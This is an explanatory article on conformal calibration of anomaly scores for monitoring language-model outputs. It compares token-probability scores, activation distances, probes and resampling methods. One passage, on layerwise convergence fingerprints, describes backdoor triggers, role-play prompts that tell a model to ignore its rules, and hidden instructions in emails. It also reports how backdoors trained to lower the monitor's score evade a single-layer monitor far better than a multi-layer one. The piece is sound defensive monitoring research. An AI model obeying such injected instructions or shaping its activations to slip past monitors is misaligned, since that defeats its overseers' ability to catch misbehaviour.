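# Lightweight and heavyweight non-conformity scores for flagging anomalous AI outputs in production

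## What a non-conformity score is and how it becomes an alarm

A non-conformity score is a number that measures how unusual an AI system's output is compared with a reference set of normal outputs. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a software agent's action or a claim in a machine-written message. A raw score is hard to act on because a value of 7.3 may be routine on one scale and alarming on another. Conformal calibration turns the score into an alarm by comparing it with the scores of outputs known to be normal, which puts a known upper limit on the rate of false alarms. The method descends from conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik first proposed in 1998 and which attaches error guarantees to the predictions of any model.

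The typical user of such an alarm is an operator who sees many outputs and few labels. For example, a company running a customer-service assistant can log every answer but can pay people to check only a small share. Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, faced the same problem in maritime surveillance, where analysts watch vessel tracks for signs of smuggling or hijacking. They pointed out that a person can't feasibly validate every classification, since the detector exists to reduce human workload. Their Conformal Anomaly Detector, first proposed in earlier work, gave the field of conformal anomaly detection its name.

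At high volume, a small error in a threshold can add hundreds of false alarms a day. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) consider a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails, analysts receive about 500 of them daily; at 1.5% they receive about 750. Ordinary threshold-setting can miss the intended rate by more than that half a percentage point. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to rate emails for phishing, and used validation data to choose a threshold that would give 1% false alarms. On new emails, the rate was 4%.

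### From a score to a p-value

Almost any rule that assigns a number to an output can serve as the score, such as the length of an answer, the improbability of its words under the model that wrote it, or a safety classifier's rating. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines the score just as broadly, as a function whose larger values indicate that a data point does not agree with the trends in earlier data. Some authors reverse the scale and give outliers low scores, so it is worth checking the direction before copying a formula.

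The calibration set consists of n normal outputs, scored by the same rule as the new output. The operator must hold these outputs out when building the score. A detector tends to give low non-conformity scores to the outputs it was fitted to, so if the calibration set included them, new outputs could look anomalous just because they were new.

Finally, the method assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. For an operator, this means assuming that a new normal output could swap places with any output in the calibration set without changing the probabilities.

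The conformal p-value is then

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

and the alarm sounds when p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the operator is willing to accept. The score, its calibration set and the alarm rule together make up a non-conformity predictor; papers more often say "conformal anomaly detector".

Suppose the operator has calibration scores from 199 normal answers and sets α at 0.02. If 3 of those scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 4/200, or 0.02, and the alarm sounds. If 4 are, p is 5/200, or 0.025, and the answer passes. The alarm therefore sounds exactly when the new score exceeds the fourth-highest calibration score, so the operator can store that one number and compare each new score against it.

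The p-value is the rank of an output's score among the calibration scores, expressed as a share. A p-value of 0.02 means that about 2% of those scores were at least as extreme, not that the output has a 2% chance of being normal or a 98% chance of having something wrong with it. The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how common anomalies are, which is not part of the formula.

### Why the bound holds for any score

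If a new answer is normal like the 199 calibration answers, and no two of the 200 scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any rank among them. The alarm sounds when the new score ranks in the top four, which happens with probability 4/200, the 2% that the operator chose. For other values of n and α, the number of ranks that trigger the alarm is α(n + 1) rounded down, so the chance of a false alarm can be slightly below α but never above it.

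Ties do not break the bound. The formula counts a calibration score equal to the new one as if it were higher, so a tie raises p and can only prevent an alarm. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) gives the underlying result that exchangeable variables have uniformly distributed ranks and that ties shift the ranks in one direction only. When the scores are distinct, the bound is also fairly tight. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks claims in the messages AI agents exchange while running an energy system, uses the same p-value and gives a lower limit of α minus 1/(n + 1) for this case. With 199 calibration answers, the average false-alarm rate is then within half a percentage point of the target.

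Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator matters when the calibration set is small. Suppose n is 100 and α is 0.01. Without the correction, the share is k/100, which would permit an alarm even when one calibration score equals or exceeds the new one. Two of the new score's 101 possible ranks would then trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm rate would be almost 2%, nearly double the target. With the correction, the alarm sounds only when every calibration score is below the new one, and the rate is 1/101.

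This argument holds however good or bad the score is. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains why by treating the procedure as a permutation test, which measures how extreme the observed arrangement of the data is among all possible rearrangements. Such a test is valid for any statistic, so long as the data are exchangeable. For the simple formula above, the scoring rule must also stay fixed while it scores the calibration set and the new output. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, a package that adds conformal calibration to existing anomaly detectors. The paper warns that several detectors in the popular PyOD library do not meet this condition, because their scores do not come from a fixed function after training.

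The guarantee has two limits. First, if the traffic or the model changes after calibration, exchangeability fails and the bound no longer holds as stated. Second, the 2% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new outputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average may be little comfort to a company that collects one calibration set and uses it for a long time. If that set contains too few high scores, the threshold is too low and the real false-alarm rate stays above α. Larger calibration sets reduce this excess.

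### What the bound leaves open

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal outputs that raise an alarm. The detection rate, called power in statistics and often recall in machine learning, is the share of anomalous outputs that raise one. Calibration bounds the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate.

A score can satisfy the 2% bound on false alarms and still be useless for detecting anomalies. If the score is a random number drawn afresh for each output, normal and anomalous outputs both raise alarms 2% of the time. If every output gets the same score, all scores tie and p is always 1, so there are no false alarms but no detections either. If the score is lower for bad outputs than for good ones, it can detect fewer than 2% of anomalies and still satisfy the bound.

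Bista and colleagues compared three scores that were all meant to work. They calibrated each one with the same rule, the same 2,000 legitimate emails and α = 0.01, then tested it on 7,991 other emails. One score came from BERT, a small language model they had trained for the task. The other two came from prompting Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, general-purpose models without that training.

| Score | Distinct score values | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
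|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.006 | 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 0.008 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 0.001 | 0.564 |

All three kept false alarms under the promised 1%, while the share of bad emails caught ranged from just over half to nearly all. GPT-4o's result also shows the drawback of ties. Its score took only ten distinct values, so many emails shared a score. The calibrated threshold had to move past a whole group of tied emails, which pushed the false-alarm rate far below what the operator had allowed. The emails were written by people and spammers, so the results don't directly measure how well these scores flag anomalous AI outputs. The detection rates are probably also too high, because a simple text classifier could tell which public collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, and BERT may owe part of its success to recognising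 collections.

Controlling false alarms reliably takes a decision rule with guarantees, but how many anomalies are missed depends almost entirely on the score. Hennhöfer and colleagues conclude that reliable anomaly detection comes from such rules and that better scores alone do not provide it. They also acknowledge that a weak score may yield valid p-values but few true discoveries. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the single most important decision in applying conformal prediction.

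An operator with a collection of known failures can instead calibrate on those and guarantee a minimum detection rate, because the ranking argument works for whatever group supplies the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does this for hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, in an experiment where all the calibration data are hallucinated answers. Calibrating this way does not limit false alarms. The guarantee also covers only failures exchangeable with the ones already collected, while operators who watch for anomalies usually worry about failures that nobody has seen yet.

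To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomalous output scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks outputs, so it is informative even in studies of hallucination detectors and safety classifiers that never applied conformal calibration.

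AUROC can still mislead an operator who needs a strict threshold. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a gate that rejects requests outside a language model's intended service, and compared several scores for it. On one test with banking and travel questions, a score based on distance from normal activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text) and a score based on a single direction in those activations both had an AUROC of 0.80. Catching 95% of the out-of-scope requests would have meant rejecting 96% of valid requests with the distance score and 58% with the directional one. Both rates are from before calibration and would be too high for a live service, but AUROC doesn't show the large difference between them.

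### What the alarm means

An alarm is evidence that an output does not belong with the calibration set, so the choice of calibration set determines what "anomalous" means. If an operator calibrates on ordinary traffic, the alarm flags unusual outputs. The SCOPE gate works similarly, but it scores requests before the model answers them. Its calibration data are requests within the service's scope. For a shop's assistant, these could be questions about orders and returns, and a request for medical advice should stand out.

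Calibrating on verified answers makes the alarm a test for error. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) built a calibration set of this kind for question answering. They sampled 20 answers to each question and compared each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. A question could enter the set only if at least 18 of its 20 answers passed. The bound therefore covers questions that the model answers in words close to the reference. A correct answer in different words can fail the test, and a wrong one that shares phrases with the reference can pass, so this set, like any set labelled by a machine, is only loosely verified.

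An alarm calibrated on harmless outputs is meant to flag harmful ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes such a threshold, set on independent safe examples, as a possible way to deploy its detector, but its reported experiments had no separate calibration step. The paper also notes that controlling false positives does not by itself limit the share of unsafe cases the detector misses.

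None of these choices makes the score sensitive to what the operator cares about. Changing the calibration set moves the threshold but doesn't change how the score ranks outputs. For example, if the score is the length of an answer and the calibration set consists of verified answers, at most 2% of correct answers will raise an alarm on average, but the alarm will still go off only for long answers.

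This matters most for operators who calibrate on ordinary traffic and hope to catch mistakes. Because the predictor is designed to flag unusual outputs rather than wrong ones, it raises an alarm for a correct answer in Icelandic if the service nearly always replies in English, and it passes a popular misconception that the model repeats in its usual fluent manner.

Another weakness of ordinary traffic as a calibration set is that it already contains some anomalies. In the example with 199 answers, if four bad outputs had the four highest scores, the threshold would be the lowest of those scores, and a later failure of the same kind would have to score higher than that to raise an alarm. The false-alarm bound still holds, because the threshold is higher than it would have been with clean data, but detection gets worse. In Laxhammar and Falkman's remedy, people label only the cases that the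 detector flags, and every new case joins the reference data unless a person has confirmed it as anomalous, so anomalies that never raise an alarm still get in.

### Full, split and cross-validated calibration

The procedure described so far, with a fixed score and a separate calibration set, is the split or inductive form. Laxhammar and Falkman's original detector used the full form, which has no separate calibration set. When a new case arrives, the detector adds it to all the earlier cases and scores each case, including the new one, against all the others. The p-value comes from the new case's rank among these scores, with a random number to break ties. The ranking argument still holds because the new case is scored in the same way as the old ones. Every earlier case also helps define what is normal.

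Recalculating the scores takes a lot of computation. With 999 earlier cases, each new case requires 1,000 scores, each against a slightly different reference set. If a score requires training a model, that could mean 1,000 training runs before the operator knows whether to release one answer. The split version instead uses one portion of the data to define the score and another to supply calibration scores, which the operator computes once and stores. A new output then needs only one score and a comparison, which made live use practical. *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* introduced the split version for anomaly detection and names computational efficiency as its main advantage. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, present both versions before applying the split one to language-model agents.

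Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for calibration. Dividing 200 normal examples in half leaves 100 calibration scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. An operator who sets α to 0.005 would never get an alarm.

Cross-validated variants lie between the two forms. They divide the normal examples into groups, for example ten, fit the detector once with each group left out, and score each example with the detector fitted without it. All 200 examples now supply calibration scores, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/201. Leave-one-out variants fit the detector once per example, and bootstrap variants draw random samples with replacement instead of using fixed groups. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) defines the whole family and acknowledges its main weakness, which is that reusing the same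 data for fitting and calibration breaks the symmetry that the ranking argument needs. The guarantee is therefore only approximate and depends on the detector being stable when a few examples change. Some versions also keep all the fitted detectors and run each new case through every one, which brings back some of the extra computation in live use.

The choice between the full and split forms matters mainly when the score has to be fitted to the operator's own traffic to capture what normal looks like. Many scores for AI outputs come from a model that already exists, such as the probability a language model gave to its own words or the rating of a ready-made safety classifier. These scores need no fitting to the reference data, so every normal example can go into the calibration set, and the two forms give the same p-value apart from their treatment of ties. With the nonconform package, an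 operator can take a detector that is already in service and calibrate it on held-out normal data.

### Lightweight and heavyweight scores

Split calibration removes most of the computation needed to turn a score into an alarm, but the score itself must still be computed. A lightweight score adds almost no computation to the run that produced the output. A heavyweight score needs further runs of the model, or a run of a second model. These labels describe two ends of a range; they are not standard terms, and there is no agreed boundary between them. Li and colleagues do call their SCOPE readout "lightweight". It is a weighted sum, with learned weights, of activations the model has already computed, and they contrast it with methods that need several generations for each request. The hallucination scores that Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined are closer to the heavyweight end. They compare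 20 sampled answers to the same question, so a service that would otherwise produce one answer produces many times as much text. A small safety classifier that reads each answer once falls in between, since it is a second model but may be far smaller than the model it checks.

Whether a score is lightweight or heavyweight depends on how much computation it adds per output, excluding one-time setup. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, is lightweight even though it may need thousands of labelled examples before it works. Calibration is also one-time setup. For a score that takes 20 runs per output, calibrating on 199 outputs takes 3,980 runs once, while scoring 10,000 outputs a day takes 200,000 runs daily.

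The calibration formula is the same for lightweight and heavyweight scores. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) applies it to a score produced by several agents debating a row in a table, and describes the conformal step as a wrapper separate from the debate method. An operator can therefore replace a lightweight score with a heavyweight one, recalibrate, and keep the same guarantee about false alarms.

Bista and colleagues tried a modest version of that exchange on their emails. They ran GPT-4o with random sampling, first once per email and then three times with the ratings averaged, and recalibrated each version at α = 0.01. Averaging raised the detection rate from 0.285 to 0.732, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.005. It also raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, which allowed the threshold to be set more finely. The single sampled run is a weak baseline, though, because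 one run of GPT-4o without random sampling had already reached a detection rate of 0.564 at a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

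## Lightweight scores from a single run of the model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from activations in dozens of layers. A service usually discards these probabilities and activations once it has the answer. Lightweight scores use them and need only a little extra arithmetic.

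### Scores from token probabilities

Suppose an answer has T tokens and the model gave probability p_t to the token it wrote at position t. The most familiar score is the average improbability of those tokens:

mean negative log-probability = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_T) / T

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this mean. It ranks answers in the same order as the mean, so both give the same conformal p-values and an operator needs only one. Another score uses only the largest −log p_t, which belongs to the least likely token. *HD-NDEs* (2025), a paper on hallucination detection, computes both the mean and the maximum for each sentence as baselines.

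The two can flag different answers as suspicious. Suppose a shop's AI assistant writes two answers of 20 tokens each. In answer A, 19 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one, part of an invented delivery date, has a probability of 0.01. In answer B, every token has a probability of 0.75 because there are many natural ways to phrase the reply.

| Score | Answer A (invented date) | Answer B (harmless) |
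|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-probability | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Perplexity | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Largest −log p_t | 4.61 | 0.29 |

The harmless answer is slightly more unusual by the mean, but the invented date stands out clearly when answers are scored by their least likely token. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks at the least likely token in each reasoning step for the same reason. One invented name or wrong logical connector often comes with a sharp drop in probability, which would be hidden by averaging in function words that the model predicts with high confidence. The paper uses the token's position to decide which activations to read. It also tries a version with the five least likely tokens, so that a single outlier doesn't determine the result.

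Two further scores use the alternatives the model could have written:

entropy at position t = −(sum over every vocabulary token v of p_t(v) × log p_t(v))

margin at position t = highest probability − second-highest probability

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. A small margin means the top two tokens are nearly tied, so the non-conformity score is one minus the margin. An operator can average either score over the answer or take its most extreme value. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which adapts token scores to robots whose control model outputs actions as tokens, notes that log-probability depends on the token sampled, while entropy reflects the full distribution. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever token it samples. The negative log-probability is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for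 the unlikely one, so it shows when the model has sampled an unlikely token and entropy does not.

For short factual answers, a score may need only one token position. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) uses only the first token that carries content, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". The method takes the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and divides the entropy of those probabilities by log 100 so that the score runs from 0 to 1. The idea is that the first token of an answer to "Who wrote Hamlet?" already commits the model to a name.

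The study tested this lightweight score on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a heavyweight score based on agreement among ten further sampled answers, which a second model grouped by meaning. The difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, so it is safer to call the two scores equal on this task. The study applied no conformal calibration and covered only short answers in English.

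Results on other tasks are much less encouraging. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested token margin and negative log-probability on six models, using them in a conformal procedure that limits errors among the answers a service releases. The two scores had average AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.79 for extracting data into JSON, a structured text format, but only 0.49 to 0.54 for picking out names in text and answering multiple-choice questions, which is close to guessing. They reached only about 0.6 on the TriviaQA question set, compared with 0.76 for first-token entropy in Gabriel and Wang's tests. The two studies used different models and tests of correctness, so the gap doesn't show how much reading only the first token helps.

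### Distance from reference activations

Distance scores measure whether the model's internal state is unusual. Let h be a list of activations, typically from one layer at the last token or averaged over all tokens. From reference outputs, the operator computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is then

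D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

This measures distance in units of normal variation. A shift of 2 is four standard deviations for an activation whose standard deviation is 0.5, but only half a standard deviation for one whose standard deviation is 4. A diagonal version takes less compute because it ignores the correlations and needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each activation. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the closest stored reference output, or to the k-th closest, so it needs no summary of the reference outputs.

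These scores need very different amounts of storage. With 4,096 activations, a score that uses a diagonal covariance matrix stores about 8,000 numbers, while one that uses the full matrix stores almost 17 million. A nearest-neighbour score with 10,000 reference outputs stores 41 million numbers and computes 10,000 distances for every new output unless it uses a search index.

Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, compared these scores with perplexity on Llama2-7B, an older open model that they had fine-tuned on medical exam questions. They then mixed in questions from other subjects. For computer science and law, both distances had AUROCs of at least 0.997, while perplexity had 0.59 and 0.71. For clinical knowledge and anatomy, which are close to the reference subject, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.43 and 0.31. These values are below chance, so the outside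 questions tended to lie closer to the reference mean than the reference questions did.

Subtracting the distance to a second, background collection raised the figures to 0.69 and 0.73. Taking the activations from the small add-on matrices used in the medical training, instead of from the model's last layer, raised them to 0.81 and 0.73. Distance was still poor at telling wrong answers from right ones on the medical questions, where no version did better than 0.53. Adding the entropy of the answer token brought the best result to 0.59.

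Similarity-distance-magnitude scores add information about whether the model was right in similar cases. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, trains a small network on a model's activations to choose among classes, such as "correct" and "incorrect". The score combines three quantities:

- Similarity, q, counts training examples outward from the new case, starting with the nearest, and stops at the first one that the network misclassified or placed in a different class from the new case.
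- Distance, d, is the share of labelled calibration examples that lie farther from their nearest training example than the new case does. Schmaltz computes this share for each class and keeps the lowest.
- Magnitude, z_i, is the network's ordinary output for class i.

The probability for class i is (2 + q) raised to the power d × z_i, divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Suppose the network's outputs z_i are 2 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". With q = 8 and d = 1, the probability of "correct" is 100/101, or 0.99. If there are no similar training examples, q is 0 and the probability drops to 0.80. If the case lies farther from the training data than any calibration example did, d is 0 and the probability is 0.50 whatever the network's output. Schmaltz builds a separate calibration method on top of this, but one minus the highest class probability could also serve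 as a non-conformity score. Each new case needs a nearest-neighbour search, so the score is less lightweight when the training set is large.

### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, apply Mahalanobis distance to the way activations change from layer to layer. Their premise is that these changes are smooth for ordinary inputs, while an input that diverts the model from its normal behaviour causes a jump at some depth. They compute the score when the model has read the prompt but written nothing, so it predicts a bad output instead of examining one. The calculation has four steps:

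1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's activations from the next layer's: δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ.
2. Score each layer by the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of δ_ℓ, with means and standard deviations from 200 clean examples.
3. Put the layer scores on a common scale, giving a list z with one entry per layer, and compute D = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)]. Here z̄ is the mean of z over the clean examples and P is an inverse covariance matrix, estimated with a correction that keeps it stable when examples are few.
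4. Withhold the answer if D exceeds the 90th percentile of the clean examples' scores.

The extra work slowed the model by less than 0.1%. The main test covered 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor attack. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in training that makes a model misbehave. Without a defence, nearly all of the attacks worked almost every time. With the score in place, average attack success fell to 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The paper's headline figures for the last two models are 4.2% and 1.3%, because they leave out one combination on each where the model misbehaved even without the trigger.

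The same method flagged 92–100% of role-play prompts telling the model to ignore its rules. It also caught every plain-text instruction that the researchers had hidden in emails or coding questions. Malicious code hidden in coding questions was harder to detect, with detection rates ranging from 43% on Llama-3 to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

Min and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10% but got averages of 12.5–15.7% in the backdoor tests and up to 22% elsewhere. They attribute the excess to random variation with only 200 examples. But chance alone should push the rate below the target about as often as above it, and the rate was above 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoor combinations.

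The leave-one-out procedure probably contributes to this because it refits only the covariance matrix in step 3. The means and standard deviations in step 2 still come from all 200 examples, including the one being scored, which makes these examples look more normal than new ones. Split calibration, with 100 examples used to fit the score and the other 100 to set the threshold, would remove this bias.

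Combining all the layers also makes the score harder to evade. Min and colleagues trained backdoors to lower the score. At the strongest setting, their three attacks succeeded 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of the time. Against a version that monitored a single late layer, all three succeeded at least 90% of the time.

### Probes and how they combine tokens

Distance scores need only normal examples, whereas a probe needs examples of both classes, such as harmful and harmless requests. A linear probe multiplies the activations x_j at token j by learned weights w and adds up the products, which gives the token a score a_j = w · x_j. A text has many tokens, so the designer must choose a pooling rule to combine their scores into one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the main options.

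| Pooling | Score for a text of n tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | (a_1 + … + a_n) / n |
| Moving average | E_j = 0.5 × a_j + 0.5 × E_(j−1), starting from E_0 = 0; keep the largest E_j |
| Attention | sum of e^(q·y_j) × (v·y_j), divided by the sum of e^(q·y_j) |
| Maximum | largest v·y_j |
| Rolling window | largest attention-weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens |

In the last three rows, y_j is the output of a small neural network applied to x_j, and q and v are learned weight vectors. The full attention and maximum designs use several sets of these weights and add up the results.

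Pooling matters most for long texts. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score 5 and the rest score 0. The mean is only 0.005, which is hard to distinguish from the mean of a normal prompt, while the moving average reaches almost 5 and the maximum is 5. If only one token scores 5, the maximum is still 5 but the moving average peaks at 2.5, so the moving average is less sensitive to a single stray token. Attention pooling can learn to give relevant tokens more weight, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

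The computation is tiny with any pooling method. A linear probe on 4,096 activations needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion.

Probes can also predict what a model will do before it writes anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using activations from layer 18 of 32 at the last token of the prompt. In their main experiment, the probe predicted which class the model would choose after reasoning in writing, for example whether a review was positive. If the probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. Across 27 datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

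Other probes served as early warnings, and how often they were confident enough to be useful varied widely:

- **Refusals.** Probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They were confident on 83% of prompts in a test with malicious requests, but on only 15% in one of two tests with unanswerable questions. More than 90% of the confident predictions were right.
- **Format errors.** When the model had to answer in JSON, the probe was confident on over 8% of cases in two datasets and on none in a third. Its accuracy when confident was as low as 84%.
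- **Low confidence.** Probes that predicted whether the answer would have high perplexity, or whether the model would say it was unsure, typically gave a prediction for about 4% of cases.

Ashok and May describe their calibration as conformal, but it targets accuracy among confident predictions and does not bound false alarms. They choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the held-out predictions that meet it are right. This rule does not correct for the size of the held-out set, which may be one reason the JSON result fell short of 90%. An operator who wants a false-alarm bound can use the probe's estimated probability of a format error as the score and calibrate it on outputs that followed the format.

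### What each score needs

| Score | Stored besides the threshold | Work per output | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or largest negative log-probability | Nothing | One pass over the token probabilities | Probability of each written token |
| Margin | Nothing | One subtraction per token | Two highest probabilities at each position |
| Entropy | Nothing | One sum over the vocabulary per token | Full distribution, or the top part of it as an approximation |
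| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance | One matrix multiplication | Activations |
| Nearest neighbour | All reference activations | Search through them | Activations |
| Similarity-distance-magnitude | Small network and its labelled training examples | Small network and a search | Activations, or a substitute built from the model's output |
| Probe | Learned weights | One weighted sum per token, then pooling | Activations |

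Many companies use a model through a closed API. Some APIs return the probability of each generated token along with a few alternatives, so the operator can compute the mean, the least likely token and the margin, and can approximate the entropy. Others return only text, so none of these scores can be computed. The operator can still ask the model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100, but in Gabriel and Wang's experiments this had an average AUROC of only 0.70.

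Providers normally don't share activations, so distances and probes are mostly useful to providers and to operators who run an open model. A probe is also trained on one model's activations, so a model update can make it unreliable.

### Why lightweight scores miss anomalies

Token probabilities measure how predictable the words are to the model, not whether the statement is true, so a popular misconception can have a high probability at every token. Gabriel and Wang say they do not expect their score to catch such confident falsehoods. In Kotte's tests, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% while average error ranged from 3% to 80%, and the models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most errors.

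Activations don't solve this problem. When Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, the probes performed close to chance. Ashok and May suggest that a simple probe can only use knowledge the model already has.

Min and colleagues tested their score on 817 questions about common misconceptions and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58, close to chance. An attack moves the activations away from their usual position as the model reads the prompt, but a question that leads to a false answer can produce ordinary activations. In a quarter of Llama-3's layers, scores varied more for questions the model answered wrongly. A score that measured spread might therefore detect some errors, although on Gemma-2 the overall spread was about the same for right and wrong answers.

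Length distorts both of the basic token scores. The invented date from the earlier example raised the mean from 0.05 to 0.28 in a 20-token answer, but would raise it only to 0.07 in a 200-token answer. The least likely token has the opposite problem, because a long answer has more chances to contain a rare word. If one ordinary token in 500 has a probability below 0.01, and these tokens occur independently, about 4% of normal 20-token answers and 63% of normal 500-token answers contain one. Calibrating on a mixture of lengths still bounds the overall false-alarm rate, but most of the false alarms will fall on long answers.

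First-token entropy is less affected by answer length. Gabriel and Wang found that this link almost disappeared on one trivia dataset once they accounted for wrong answers being longer. On the other dataset, a weak correlation of about −0.18 between confidence and length remained for two of the three models.

Uncertainty about wording also causes false alarms. A model that reliably names Paris as the capital of France may be equally likely to begin its answer with "Paris" or "The". The first token then has high entropy and no margin, even though both openings lead to the same answer.

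Probes can also fail by learning a feature that only correlates with the target. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but across seven models their accuracy was between 0% and 43% on two collections of malicious requests that were not used in training. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, which suggested that wording alone could explain the probes' high accuracy there.

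To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite malicious requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o changed their sentence structure too, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. Individual words also caused false alarms, with the probes flagging 40–80% of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

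Conformal calibration can't fix a probe like this. If the calibration set contains many innocent questions with alarming words, the threshold rises and more malicious requests get through. If the set contains no such questions but live traffic does, the bound on false alarms no longer holds.

The probes may have learned more than their collapse on unseen collections suggests. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single malicious collection and measured accuracy at the probe's built-in threshold, which could be badly placed for new data even if the probe still ranked examples usefully. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained on many collections, tested on one left out of training, and measured AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. With Llama-3.1-8B, they obtained an AUROC of 0.81 on one of the collections where Wang and colleagues' probes had failed.

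David and Fomin then added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. They read the probe at the end of the instruction and removed the instruction before the model answered, so the reply was unchanged. Averaged over nine collections, this raised AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, which had little room to improve. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well. The gain therefore seems to come from asking the model to classify rather than from mentioning harm. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

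## Heavyweight scores from repeated runs and second models

A single run shows only one of the answers a model might have given. If a shop's AI assistant invents a delivery date, a second run will often produce a different one, whereas a date copied from the order record usually stays the same. Heavyweight scores use extra computation to test an answer by rerunning the model on the same question, switching off parts of the model to see whether the answer changes, or having a second model, called a verifier, judge the answer.

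### Semantic entropy and other resampling scores

The best-known resampling score is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model may name the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib in one run and a slightly different, wrong one in the next. Because a model can word the same answer in many ways, the method groups the answers by meaning first:

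1. Sample K answers to the question, typically ten, with random sampling switched on.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group, using an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another. If the two answers imply each other, the new one joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. Let p_k be the share of answers in group k, and compute −(sum over all groups of p_k × log p_k).

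Suppose the shop's assistant answers the same question about a delivery ten times. It gives Tuesday six times, Wednesday three times and Friday once. The shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, which totals 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

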